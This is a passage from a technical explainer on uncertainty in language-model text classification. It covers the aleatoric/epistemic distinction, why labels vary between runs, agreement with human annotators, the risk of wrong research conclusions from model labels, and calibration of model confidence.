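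In the last case, a doubt vanishes when someone adds a feature. Take the review "It was over in ten minutes", and suppose that half the reviews with these words praise dentists and half complain about theme-park rides. The best label distribution is 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit. If the classifier also sees the type of business, the entropy can drop to 0. In general, where $Y$ is the label, $X$ the text and $Z$ the added feature,

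$$H(Y \mid X, Z) \le H(Y \mid X)$$

so extra information never increases the uncertainty on average. It can do so for a single text: "Well done!" looks positive until the thread reveals a quarrel.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) repeats a well-known example of this kind from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, in which two classes overlap on one feature and separate when a second is added. It describes the change as aleatoric uncertainty turning into epistemic uncertainty, while *JUCAL* (2026) describes it as reducing aleatoric uncertainty by reformulating the problem. The second description is easier to work with because it treats the review alone and the review plus business type as two different inputs. The uncertainty about the review alone is still aleatoric, and a model given both the review and the business type still needs to know that people like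 short visits to the dentist.

### What "irreducible" depends on

In all three cases, the kind of uncertainty depends on what one is allowed to change. Liang and colleagues, following Hüllermeier and Waegeman, state that the two kinds have meaning only relative to sets of possible inputs, possible outputs and candidate models, and a probability distribution over inputs and outputs. For a text classifier, these are the text with its context, the label list, the model class, and the population of texts and annotators. The codebook also belongs on this list because it determines which labels are correct.

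The choice of labels affects how much annotators disagree. "Great food, terrible service" divides annotators who must choose between positive and negative, but they will probably agree if "mixed" is also an option. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats doubt about whether the categories suit the problem as a third kind of uncertainty, ontological uncertainty. A model can perfectly predict how annotators split between positive and negative even when the label list is poor.

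The model class matters because some models cannot represent the distinctions a task requires. A classifier that only counts words receives identical counts for "The food was good, not bad" and "The food was bad, not good". If the two are equally common, it can do no better than 50/50 on either, however much training data it has. A model that takes word order into account can distinguish them. Kirchhof and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how to classify this leftover error. Some define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever the best model in the chosen class cannot remove, which makes the word counter's uncertainty aleatoric. Others reserve the term for what no model could remove given the same input, so they would call the word counter's uncertainty epistemic. The second definition suits language-model classifiers better, because replacing one model with another is routine and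 a label that a stronger model would get right is worth another attempt.

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* likewise holds that the distinction is unambiguous only within a given model of analysis, and *The frame problem in quantitative practice* calls it a decision about where to stop refining. Physics may be an exception. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts that many uncertainties depend on the model class but separates them from randomness built into the underlying theory. Text labels have no obvious equivalent to that randomness, because one could in principle always ask the writer what they meant, though the writer may have been undecided.

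Doubt is "irreducible" if it will remain as long as the text, context, codebook, label list and class of models stay the same.

### Conflicting definitions

Kirchhof and colleagues go further and argue that the two-way split is badly defined, even for a single input with everything else fixed. Their main example, which also appears in ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (2025), compares two models answering a yes-or-no question. Applied to the opioid tweets, one model has concluded that either every use of "blues" in some community refers to pills or none does, and it considers the two equally likely. The other considers every rate of pill references from 0% to 100% equally likely. Which model has more epistemic uncertainty?

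| Definition of epistemic uncertainty | All or none | Any rate possible |
|---|---|---|
| How much the plausible models disagree about the label | 1 bit, the maximum | 0.28 bits |
| How many models remain plausible | Close to zero | The maximum |
| How far the text is from the training data | Depends on the texts seen in training | Depends on the texts seen in training |

The definitions based on disagreement and on the number of models rank the two cases in opposite orders, and both are reasonable. The all-or-none model has almost finished learning because it lacks only one fact, but every label depends on that fact. Someone choosing which text to label next would care about the disagreement, because one labelled tweet would supply the missing fact. Someone asking how much the model has learned about the community might prefer to count the possibilities it has excluded.

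Young finds another conflict in the two-forum example. Under the usual disagreement formula, the whole bit of uncertainty is epistemic. But epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as uncertainty that disappears with more training data, and more data from the first forum never helps. The formula and the definition cannot both be right unless the definition specifies which data one may collect.

The objection also has an empirical side. ICLR Blogposts cites tests of twelve estimation methods in which scores meant to measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The aleatoric scores detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic scores. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the scores, but it may show only that the methods fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

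Some papers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in ways that fit no shared definition. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to state its confidence in answers to factual questions. They call a wrong answer epistemic if the model gave it with a confidence above 0.5, or in an assertive tone, and aleatoric if the model hedged. In one of their examples, the model identifies Alice Paul as the founder of the National Women's Party, then writes that it could not find Paul's birthplace. They classify this error as aleatoric, although a better-informed model would know her birthplace.

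Training cut the share of "epistemic" errors from 92.4% to 34.9%, but accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The model had usefully learned to express uncertainty, but it lacked the answers about as often as before. Calling the errors "epistemic" can make this change in confidence look like a large gain in knowledge.

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) swaps the usual meanings of "aleatoric" and "epistemic". It uses "epistemic" for ambiguous questions, such as one asking when a Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, and "aleatoric" for a model's lack of knowledge. This does not affect the experiments, which excluded ambiguous questions and studied missing knowledge.

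| Situation | Usual term | Guo and colleagues | Yona and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a fact and gives a confident wrong answer | Epistemic | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| The model lacks a fact and hedges a wrong answer | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Aleatoric |
| The question has several readings | Aleatoric | Either, depending on the tone of a wrong answer | Epistemic |

Other papers give the same formula opposite names, so readers comparing results have to check what each team measured.

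Liang and colleagues (November 2026) sort methods into four "lenses" by where in the model they observe uncertainty, leaving aside the dispute over its kinds. The structural lens covers the updates that individual components of the network make, and the representational lens covers the internal state those updates add up to. The distributional lens covers token probabilities, and the semantical lens covers the meanings of possible answers. Each step from one lens to the next discards some information. In one of their illustrations, a small model's sampled answers to a mathematics question all give the same wrong result, while its internal state resembles that of an uncertain model. In another, the token probabilities for an opinion question are spread over many phrasings of a single view.

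The lenses help explain why two methods can disagree about the same text, and why Ahdritz and colleagues' probe could detect a difference that the small model's entropy missed. They don't show whether the text is ambiguous or the model lacks knowledge. Liang and colleagues note that the difference between two wordings with the same meaning is epistemic under one lens and aleatoric under another, which broadens both terms further.

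### Why the split still guides action

Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the terms. They accept that the distinction remains useful in training, particularly for choosing which examples to label next, and ask researchers to state which definition they use and for what purpose. Their objection mainly concerns chatbots, where the user's task may be unclear and the conversation keeps changing. They grant that numerical scores for the two kinds of uncertainty have been useful in more structured tasks such as classification. A classifier working through 100,000 stored posts has a fixed list of labels and usually cannot ask anyone a question, so most of what the definition requires to be fixed is fixed.

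Within those limits, a project can use the distinction between missing knowledge and ambiguity to decide where to spend its money. If the model does not know a community's slang, the project can pay for a glossary, some labelled posts from that community or a stronger model. None of these will help if readers interpret a remark in two ways. In that case, the project can fetch the thread, change the codebook or the label list, or report the annotator distribution. A project that mistakes ignorance for ambiguity may publish a 50/50 split for tweets that anyone familiar with the slang would label without hesitation, and one that makes the opposite mistake may keep buying training data with no effect.

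Ou and colleagues consider two categories too crude for this purpose and trace uncertainty to the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities and the procedure that picks the output. This finer scheme is useful for finding faults in a model, but it would put a vague rule and a missing thread together under "input", although they need different fixes. For "Great, another meeting", a note that the thread was unavailable would help the next analyst more than the word "aleatoric", because the analyst would know to look for the thread.

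## Why the same text gets different labels

A language-model classifier can label the same 10,000 posts differently on two runs, even with the same codebook. Ambiguity and missing knowledge make this more likely because both can leave probability spread across labels. But something must also cause the label to change between runs, and what a project can do about it depends on that immediate cause.

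| Immediate cause | What changes | Does temperature zero prevent it? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The random draw from the label distribution | Yes | Token probabilities, or a vote over many runs |
| Numerical differences | The rounding inside the calculation | No | Software that fixes the order of the arithmetic |
| Prompt wording | The scores of the labels | No | Testing several wordings |
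| Order of labels or demonstrations | The scores of the labels | No | Shuffling the order |
| Change of model | The scores of the labels | No | Recording the exact version, comparing several models |

### How often two runs disagree

Suppose a model gives label $k$ the probability $p_k$, and two runs draw their labels independently. The chance that both draw label $k$ is $p_k \times p_k$. Adding this up over all the labels gives the chance that the runs agree, so the chance that they disagree is

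$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

For a 90/10 distribution, this is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18, and for an even split between two labels, it is 0.5. For the hotel review's 67/24/9 split, it is 0.49.

If all 10,000 posts had 90/10 distributions, two runs would disagree on about 1,800 of them. The totals would hardly change, because each run would give the less likely label to about 1,000 posts, but mostly to different posts. Researchers who compare only the overall percentages could miss these disagreements.

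A few repeated runs can also miss a model's uncertainty. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) describes a model that classified 3,850 passages from British police logs five times each, at a sampling temperature of 0.7, to find the passages near the boundary between labels. At that temperature, a 90/10 distribution sharpens to about 96/4 and five runs would all agree 81% of the time, so five matching labels are weak evidence that the model was certain.

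Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used many more repeats. For each of 29 questions, two small OpenAI models each compared the same two answers 50 times and chose the better one. On average, 13.3% of one model's verdicts on a question and 13.9% of the other's differed from that model's most common verdict. Most questions were much more stable (the medians were 4% and 6%), but for each model the figure exceeded 20% on eight questions. Yagubyan had deliberately paired answers of similar quality, so easier comparisons should be steadier. On average, it took a vote over 11 runs to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. Such a vote finds the model's most likely label, which may still be wrong.

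### What temperature zero hides

For the hotel review, the chance that two runs disagree falls from 0.49 at temperature 1 to 0.23 at 0.5 and to zero at temperature 0, where the model always returns the top label. Temperature doesn't change the original scores or the 67/24/9 distribution they imply. At temperature 0, a text at 51/49 and a text at 99/1 both get their top label on every run, so repeated runs no longer show that the first is more uncertain.

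Fang and colleagues repeat the usual advice to classify at temperatures between 0 and 0.3, and suggest testing several values on a small sample. The test is worthwhile because more consistent labels are not always more accurate. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), higher temperatures generally made three models less repeatable, but DeepSeek-V4 Pro became slightly more accurate as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. At 1.5, its runs failed completely. Such failures were mainly due to invalid output formats.

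Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical labels either. In Yagubyan's study, it cut the share of minority verdicts to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. Some of the remaining changes may have come from the order of the two answers, which Yagubyan shuffled between runs, and others from rounding.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model performs a huge number of such additions. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a model's output at temperature zero can vary with the number and type of processors and with the batch size, which is the number of requests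 processed together.

On a shared server, the batch depends on what other people send at the same time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still give different results in different batches. Fixing the random seed does not help, because the seed controls only the sampling. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving software has begun to use routines whose results do not depend on the batch.

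Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect on the probabilities themselves. They ran exam questions 50 times on four open models, alongside varying numbers of other questions. The raw scores fluctuated by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens, but the probabilities moved noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9. The softmax explains why. With two labels whose scores differ by $d$, the probability of the first is $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, and its sensitivity to a small change in $d$ is

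$$\frac{dp}{dd} = p(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 at an even split, 0.09 at 90/10 and 0.01 at 99/1. It is half of $D$, which for two labels is $2p(1-p)$, so the texts on which sampled runs disagree most often are also the ones whose probabilities are most sensitive to rounding.

At temperature zero, rounding changes the label only if it reverses the order of the two most probable labels. Fu and colleagues saw a shift of five percentage points in roughly 1% of the probabilities they tracked. A shift of that size could turn 52/48 into 47/53, but it would not change the label of a 90/10 text. Rounding is more likely to change the label when a model reasons before it answers, because two runs can diverge at any token of the reasoning.

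### Wording, order and choice of model

Prompt wording can change a label at any temperature. *An overview of model uncertainty and variability in LLM-based sentiment analysis* illustrates this and also shows that repeating a request can change the result. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues asked GPT-4o 100 times to rate one restaurant review from 0 (entirely negative) to 1 (entirely positive), and the scores ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. A project that counted scores above 0.5 as positive would have given the same review both labels.

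They also gave Mixtral 8x22B a set of reviews of one restaurant with two prompts, one asking for a score and the other for "positive", "neutral" or "negative". The model gave fairly high scores to some reviews it labelled negative, and low scores to some it labelled positive. It answered the two prompts separately, so sampling may account for part of the mismatch. Both tests illustrate such instability in models released in 2024, but they do not show how common it is, especially in current models.

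Yagubyan reworded the prompts for ten questions without changing their meaning, and the majority verdict over 20 runs changed in 25% of cases. Taking a majority over many runs reduces the effect of chance, but the majority can still change by chance when the split is nearly even. The order of the answers mattered for one of the two models, which favoured the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. The other favoured the first answer on 17, which could be chance. The two models agreed on 76% of the questions. The order of labels or demonstrations in a prompt may have the same effect, and a project can check by shuffling them.

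### Do models and people split on the same texts?

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested whether instability in models' labels is related to human disagreement. If the instability came only from chance differences in sampling and wording, the two would have little to do with each other. The researchers, all doctoral students, repeated yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. They drew 100 texts from each study and wrote a codebook from its published description. The three then labelled the texts independently, and 13 models from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 applied the same codebooks.

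On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between the three people was 0.87 for negative campaigning but slightly below 0 for emotive language in parliament. In the seven studies with more reliable human labels, human agreement averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral agreed with people at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, human agreement averaged only 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

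The models also disagreed with one another more on the texts that divided people. Nakamura and colleagues measured this with the same disagreement formula, $2p(1-p)$, but here $p$ is the share of the 13 models answering yes, not the share of repeated runs. In the more reliable studies, disagreement rose from 0.075 on texts where all three people agreed to 0.250 on texts where they split. In the less reliable studies, it rose from 0.085 to 0.239.

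Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguous texts and vague rules cause much of the disagreement among the three coders and among the models. Another possible explanation is that the coders and the models lacked the same specialist knowledge. To test this, the researchers recruited five experts for two of the studies and gave them the ten texts from each study on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. The test covered only forty texts, but it suggests that expertise would not have settled most of these cases. Crowd workers, 165 in all, also disagreed more on texts that divided the models.

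For one task, labeling the political content of advice to American leaders during Cold War crises, the researchers rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement between the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with them. The people had written the new rules and already seen the texts, which may have somewhat inflated their improvement. The crowd workers had no such advantage and also disagreed less under the new codebook. The clearer rules removed much of the ambiguity, but two weak models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions and could not apply them consistently.

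Inoshita and colleagues found a much weaker connection when they looked at one model at a time. They collected 640,000 responses from four models on two emotion datasets. One contained 2,000 Reddit comments, and three to five people had labelled each comment, choosing from 28 categories. Every model answered 40 times per comment, ten times at each of four temperatures. The correlation between the entropy of a model's answers and the entropy of the human labels was 0.20 to 0.24. RoBERTa, a small model fine-tuned on the same dataset, reached 0.47.

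The advantage of fine-tuning is probably smaller than that. RoBERTa was trained on the dataset's full training portion, and the researchers drew their 2,000 test comments from the whole collection without reporting that they had excluded that portion, so some of the test comments were probably in its training data. The human entropy is also a noisy target for any model because each comment has so few votes.

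Entropy here reflects both instability between answers and multiple emotions within an answer, because the models were instructed to select every emotion that applied. A model that answered "admiration, joy" 40 times would be perfectly stable and still have an entropy of 1 bit. For GPT-5.4-mini, the correlation was as high at temperature 0 (0.22) as at temperature 1 (0.21), which suggests that much of it came from multiple emotions within an answer. For the other three models, the correlation rose with temperature but never went far above 0.2.

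Inoshita and colleagues then used the human labels to correct the models' distributions. Temperature scaling sharpens or flattens a distribution by one fitted amount. Bias correction subtracts a model's average excess for each emotion. Llama, for example, chose disapproval far more often than people did. Isotonic regression fits a curve for each emotion that converts the model's share of answers into the expected human share, so that a higher model share never gives a lower human share. The table gives the average distance from the human distribution on comments not used in the fitting, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

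| Model | No correction | Temperature scaling | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression reduced the distance by 12% to 14% for three models and increased it by 4% for Qwen, which had started closest to the human labels. RoBERTa's distance was 0.299, though it probably benefited again from familiar comments. The corrections fix a model's overall tendencies, such as overusing a category, but add no information about what a particular comment means.

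### Repeating one model or comparing several

Comparing several models can reveal ambiguity that running one model repeatedly does not. Suppose seven of 13 models answer yes to a borderline text and six answer no, each giving its answer with 99% probability. Two runs of the same model would disagree about 2% of the time, while two different models would disagree more than half the time. Models with different training can draw the line between labels in different places, as annotators do, and repeated runs of one model test the text against only one of those lines.

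Nakamura and colleagues ran two tests on seven open models, and the results can be compared directly. In one, they switched six parts of the prompt on and off, including the classification rules and the description of the data, to produce 64 versions. In the other, they ran the full prompt ten times at temperature 1.

| Model | Disagreement across 64 prompts: people agree | People split | Label changed within ten runs: people agree | People split |
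|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.041 | 0.165 | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.084 | 0.181 | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.037 | 0.135 | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.053 | 0.161 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.058 | 0.157 | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.072 | 0.137 | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.186 | 0.173 | 11.9% | 15.0% |

The prompt columns cover the seven more reliable studies, and the repeated-run columns cover all 14. When the prompt changed, every model except Mistral changed its labels more often on texts that divided people than on clear texts. Mistral's labels shifted on both kinds alike. Across repeated runs, only the first three models clearly showed this difference. Gemma 3-27B gave the same label in all ten runs on 98% of the texts that divided people, but its labels on such texts changed with the prompt. Some of the 64 prompts left out the classification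 rules, so the prompt test changed more than the phrasing.

This comparison is better evidence than comparing the two studies with each other. Inoshita and colleagues used 28 emotions instead of yes-or-no questions, and a large difference between group averages can occur with only a modest correlation across individual texts.

Comparing models can fail to show that a text divides people, because models that share training data or tendencies can all give it the same answer. Models can also disagree because some lack knowledge, which is why other researchers use disagreement between models to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Nakamura and colleagues recommend dropping any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another before comparing the rest.

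A model's repeated answers can be more informative if they include reasons. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) collected ten answers to each question and had a second model read them. When the question was who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some answers named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others named Arthur Meighen, who succeeded him. The reasons show that the model knew the facts and that "in 1920" was unclear. Rewriting questions to make them clearer greatly reduced the uncertainty where the second model had attributed it to ambiguity, but had little effect where it had attributed it to missing knowledge. The study tested older models on question answering, not text classification, and the method applies only to questions on which the answers already vary.

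### What changing labels do to research

Researchers often use labels to compare groups, for example to test whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than another's. Random errors make such differences look smaller. Suppose the true shares are 60% and 40%, and a classifier gives the wrong one of two labels 10% of the time in both groups. The measured shares become 58% and 42%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. In general, an error rate of $e$ in both groups multiplies the gap by $1-2e$. Errors that are more common in one group can create a gap where none exists.

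Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this leads to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with both the human labels and the models' labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the models' labels produced a significant effect that the human labels did not, missed a significant effect that the human labels produced, or reversed its direction. The error rate was about 31% for the strongest models and 50% for the smallest, with equal weight given to hypotheses with and without a real effect.

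Neither sampling nor ambiguous texts can explain much of this. Baumann and colleagues set the temperature to zero and removed texts on which annotators disagreed, and they found no correlation between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. The remaining errors were mostly wrong labels on texts people found clear, and a model could repeat these errors on every run. The figures depend on a strict test. When a result is close to the significance threshold, a few changed labels can make a significant result non-significant, and error rates there approached 70%. Stronger models made fewer such errors, so current models should do better than those tested, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.

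The choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk. Even so, someone who tried every available combination of model and prompt could find a false effect for 94% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed. The researchers call it "LLM hacking" when such choices lead to wrong conclusions, whether deliberately or by accident. Using 100 human labels alone kept the rate of false effects to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. However, such a small sample misses more real effects.

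Nakamura and colleagues offer a method for the texts that remain ambiguous after the codebook is as clear as possible. Instead of forcing a label on each of them, a researcher calculates the result under the most extreme choices. If a share $c$ of the texts are clearly yes and a share $a$ are ambiguous, the true share of yes labels $\theta$ lies within these bounds:

$$c \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; c + a$$

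The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as no, and the upper bound counts every one as yes.

With 1,000 texts, of which 300 are clearly yes, 580 clearly no and 120 ambiguous, the share is between 30% and 42%.

A researcher can estimate how many of 1,000 texts are ambiguous by reading only a sample. Suppose 100 texts are flagged because models disagree about them, and the researcher reads 200 of the 1,000 at random. If 20 of those 200 are flagged but the researcher judges 24 to be ambiguous, the flagged count is four too low for a fifth of the collection. Multiplying four by five gives a correction of 20 for the whole collection, which raises the estimate from 100 to 120.

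The researchers applied the method to a study of which countries describe climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. They read 200 of 4,525 speech passages and judged 24 to be ambiguous. One borderline passage called climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival" but did not mention the Security Council, which the study's definition also required. An estimated difference between groups of countries can change direction depending on how one labels such passages. Standard methods gave much narrower ranges because they assume that every passage has one correct label.

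The basic formula assumes that clear texts are labeled correctly, but Baumann and colleagues' results show that this assumption is risky. In an extended version, the researcher corrects any wrong labels among the clear texts in the random sample, and the formula adjusts the bounds accordingly.

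## When models are confident in wrong labels

Running a classifier twice reveals labels that change between runs, but not wrong labels that the model gives every time with high confidence. To find those, someone has to check the model's high-confidence labels against the correct answers.

### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are right. Where $\hat{y}$ is the model's label, $y$ the correct label and $c$ the confidence, perfect calibration means that for every $p$ from 0 to 1,

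$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid c = p) = p$$

The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, define it as

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here one sorts $n$ labels into $M$ bins by confidence. For each bin $B_m$, one takes the gap between its accuracy and its average confidence, then weights the gap by the bin's share of the labels. With 100 texts and two bins, the sum might look like this:

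| Bin | Texts | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence below 80% | 40 | 70% | 60% (24 right) | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Confidence of 80% or more | 60 | 95% | 90% (54 right) | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The ECE is 0.07, so confidence is off by seven percentage points on average.

A model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident on one group of texts. Suppose a model labels 1,000 posts with 95% confidence each and gets 950 right, for an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. A hundred of the posts contain a community's slang, and the model gets only 60 of those right, compared with 890 of the other 900. The slang posts therefore account for 40 of its 50 errors. The ECE doesn't show this because all the posts fall in the same confidence bin, where slight underconfidence on the other posts cancels the overconfidence on the slang posts.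 Measuring calibration separately for each source or topic would reveal the problem, provided the project has enough checked labels from each.

Confidence scores can also have a low ECE and still be useless for deciding which labels to check. If a model is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence for every label, its ECE is 0, but its confidence scores have an AUROC of 0.5 for separating right labels from wrong ones, the same as guessing.

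### Three kinds of mismatch

Confidence misalignment usually means a gap between confidence and correctness. In text classification, a model's confidence can also fail to match how people are divided on a text's label, and its stated confidence can differ from its token probabilities.

| Confidence compared with | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Correctness | The model is 95% confident in labels that are right 60% of the time |
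| The annotator distribution | The model gives "entailment" 98% for the parachute sentence, on which 100 annotators split evenly |
| The model's own probabilities | The model writes "97% sure" when its chosen label has a token probability of 28% |

A model's expected calibration error (ECE) depends on whether its confidence is compared with majority labels or with individual annotators' votes. Suppose that on each of 100 texts, 51% of annotators choose one label and 49% choose another, and a model always picks the majority label. Against the majority labels, its ECE is only 0.02 if its confidence is 98%, but 0.49 if its confidence is 51%, which matches the annotators exactly. Against the vote of one random annotator per text, the expected gaps are 0.47 and 0. An evaluation with a single gold label per text therefore favours models whose confidence does not reflect disagreement. Toney and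 Wails (2025) found in *Certain but not Probable?* that token probabilities diverge from the right distribution even for a die roll, where that distribution is known.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the right answer from medical exam questions, then compared models' stated confidence with their token probabilities. Llama-3-8B's stated confidence averaged 97%, while the options it chose had an average probability of 28%, barely above the 25% of an even split among four options. GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 86%, and the average probability of its chosen options was 88%.

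The model also affects which signal finds more wrong labels. Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*, had three models label political stance, ideology and the framing of news about gun violence. They checked the labels from least to most confident and scored how early the errors turned up, where a random order would score 50. Ordering the labels by stated confidence scored 55 on average, and ordering them by the gap between the log probabilities of the top two labels scored 64. Most of the difference came from the two weaker models. For GPT-4o, the average scores were 63 and 66.

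### How well calibrated are current classifiers?

The broadest recent measurements come from Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*. They gave 19 language models 18 social science labelling tasks, with 7,977 texts in total and no labelled examples, and the models stated their confidence with each label. They also tested Jev, a commercial "decision model" that writes no text and returns a probability for every label on the list. The table gives medians over the 15 non-pilot tasks.

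| Model | ECE | Share of labels with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy of those labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 10% | 94% |
| Jev | 0.157 | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

A user who kept only Luna's most confident labels would keep most of the collection, but more than a third of those labels would be wrong. Opus 5 did better than Jev however the researchers divided the texts into bins, but Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than Jev when each bin held the same number of texts.

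A median across tasks can hide poor results on one of them. When the models rated the empathy of messages from an online support forum, Opus 5 was right on only 39% of them, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.514. Jev gave at least 90% confidence to its labels for 78% of the messages, but only 38% of those labels were right. In another task, the models predicted whether a conversation that had started civilly would later turn toxic, and Jev's confident labels were right 61% of the time. The opening of a conversation may not determine how it ends, so some of this uncertainty is probably aleatoric. If so, confidence above 90% would be too high for any model.

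Ibrahim and Zaki scored calibration against one gold label per text, so their results show whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy, not whether it matched how annotators' labels were distributed. All the datasets are public and older than the models, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

Smaller models did much worse in a second audit. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had eight models score texts from 0 to 100 on 14 qualities such as politeness and formality. A score counted as right if it was within a set distance of the human score, for example ten points. The calibration error of the models' stated confidence ranged from 0.34 for GPT-5-nano to 0.54 for Ministral-8B. A model can evidently be good at a task and still misjudge how often it is right. GPT-5-mini's rankings of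 the texts were the closest to people's, but its calibration error was 0.47.

Wang and colleagues also tried the common practice of discarding doubtful labels. GPT-5-nano rated about 4,000 sentences from meetings of the US central bank's rate-setting committee, and a regression related the committee's stance to changes in consumer prices. The slope was 0.086 with human labels, 0.048 with all of the model's labels, and 0.026 with only the model's labels above 90% confidence, so filtering moved the estimate further from the human one. Miscalibration may not explain the whole drop, because the filter also changed which sentences entered the regression, and Wang and colleagues did not report the human-label slope for the same subset.

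### Do knowledge gaps cause misplaced confidence?

The empathy task suggests that models can be confident in wrong labels. The best of the 2026 models reached a macro-F1 (accuracy averaged over the labels, from 0 to 100) of only 31. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, reached 72 in 2023 after fine-tuning on labelled messages, so the messages must contain enough information to predict most of the labels. The newer models probably did not know how these annotators used the scale, and their confidence did not reflect that.

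Often, though, models do show uncertainty when they lack knowledge. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1. One part of the test used 539 clear factual questions with a single answer each, so a wrong answer meant the model lacked the fact. The researchers discarded answers in order of uncertainty, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how much the accuracy of the rest improved, on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 a perfect one. Most uncertainty scores averaged between 0.5 and 0.65, while GPT-4.1's stated confidence reached 0.855. The models showed more uncertainty about most of the facts they lacked, though far from all.

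A model can also be confidently wrong without a knowledge gap. An experiment described below found that a false passage in the prompt can make a model confidently wrong about a question it otherwise answers correctly. Knowledge gaps alone therefore don't explain misplaced confidence. A gap is probably most likely to cause a confident error when the model can use a familiar meaning of the word instead, as it can with many slang words and perhaps with "empathy".

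### The same error in every sample

As in the trivia test, a model can repeat the same error on every run. On this basis, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that most methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty test whether its answers are consistent, not whether they are correct.

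Semantic entropy is computed by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and taking the entropy over the groups. "Paris" and "the capital of France" go into one group, and if every answer belongs to that group, the entropy is zero even if the right answer is Lyon. Counting repeated labels in text classification has the same problem, since each answer is already a label and the grouping is trivial. Other methods build a network of similarities between answers and estimate how many clusters it contains.

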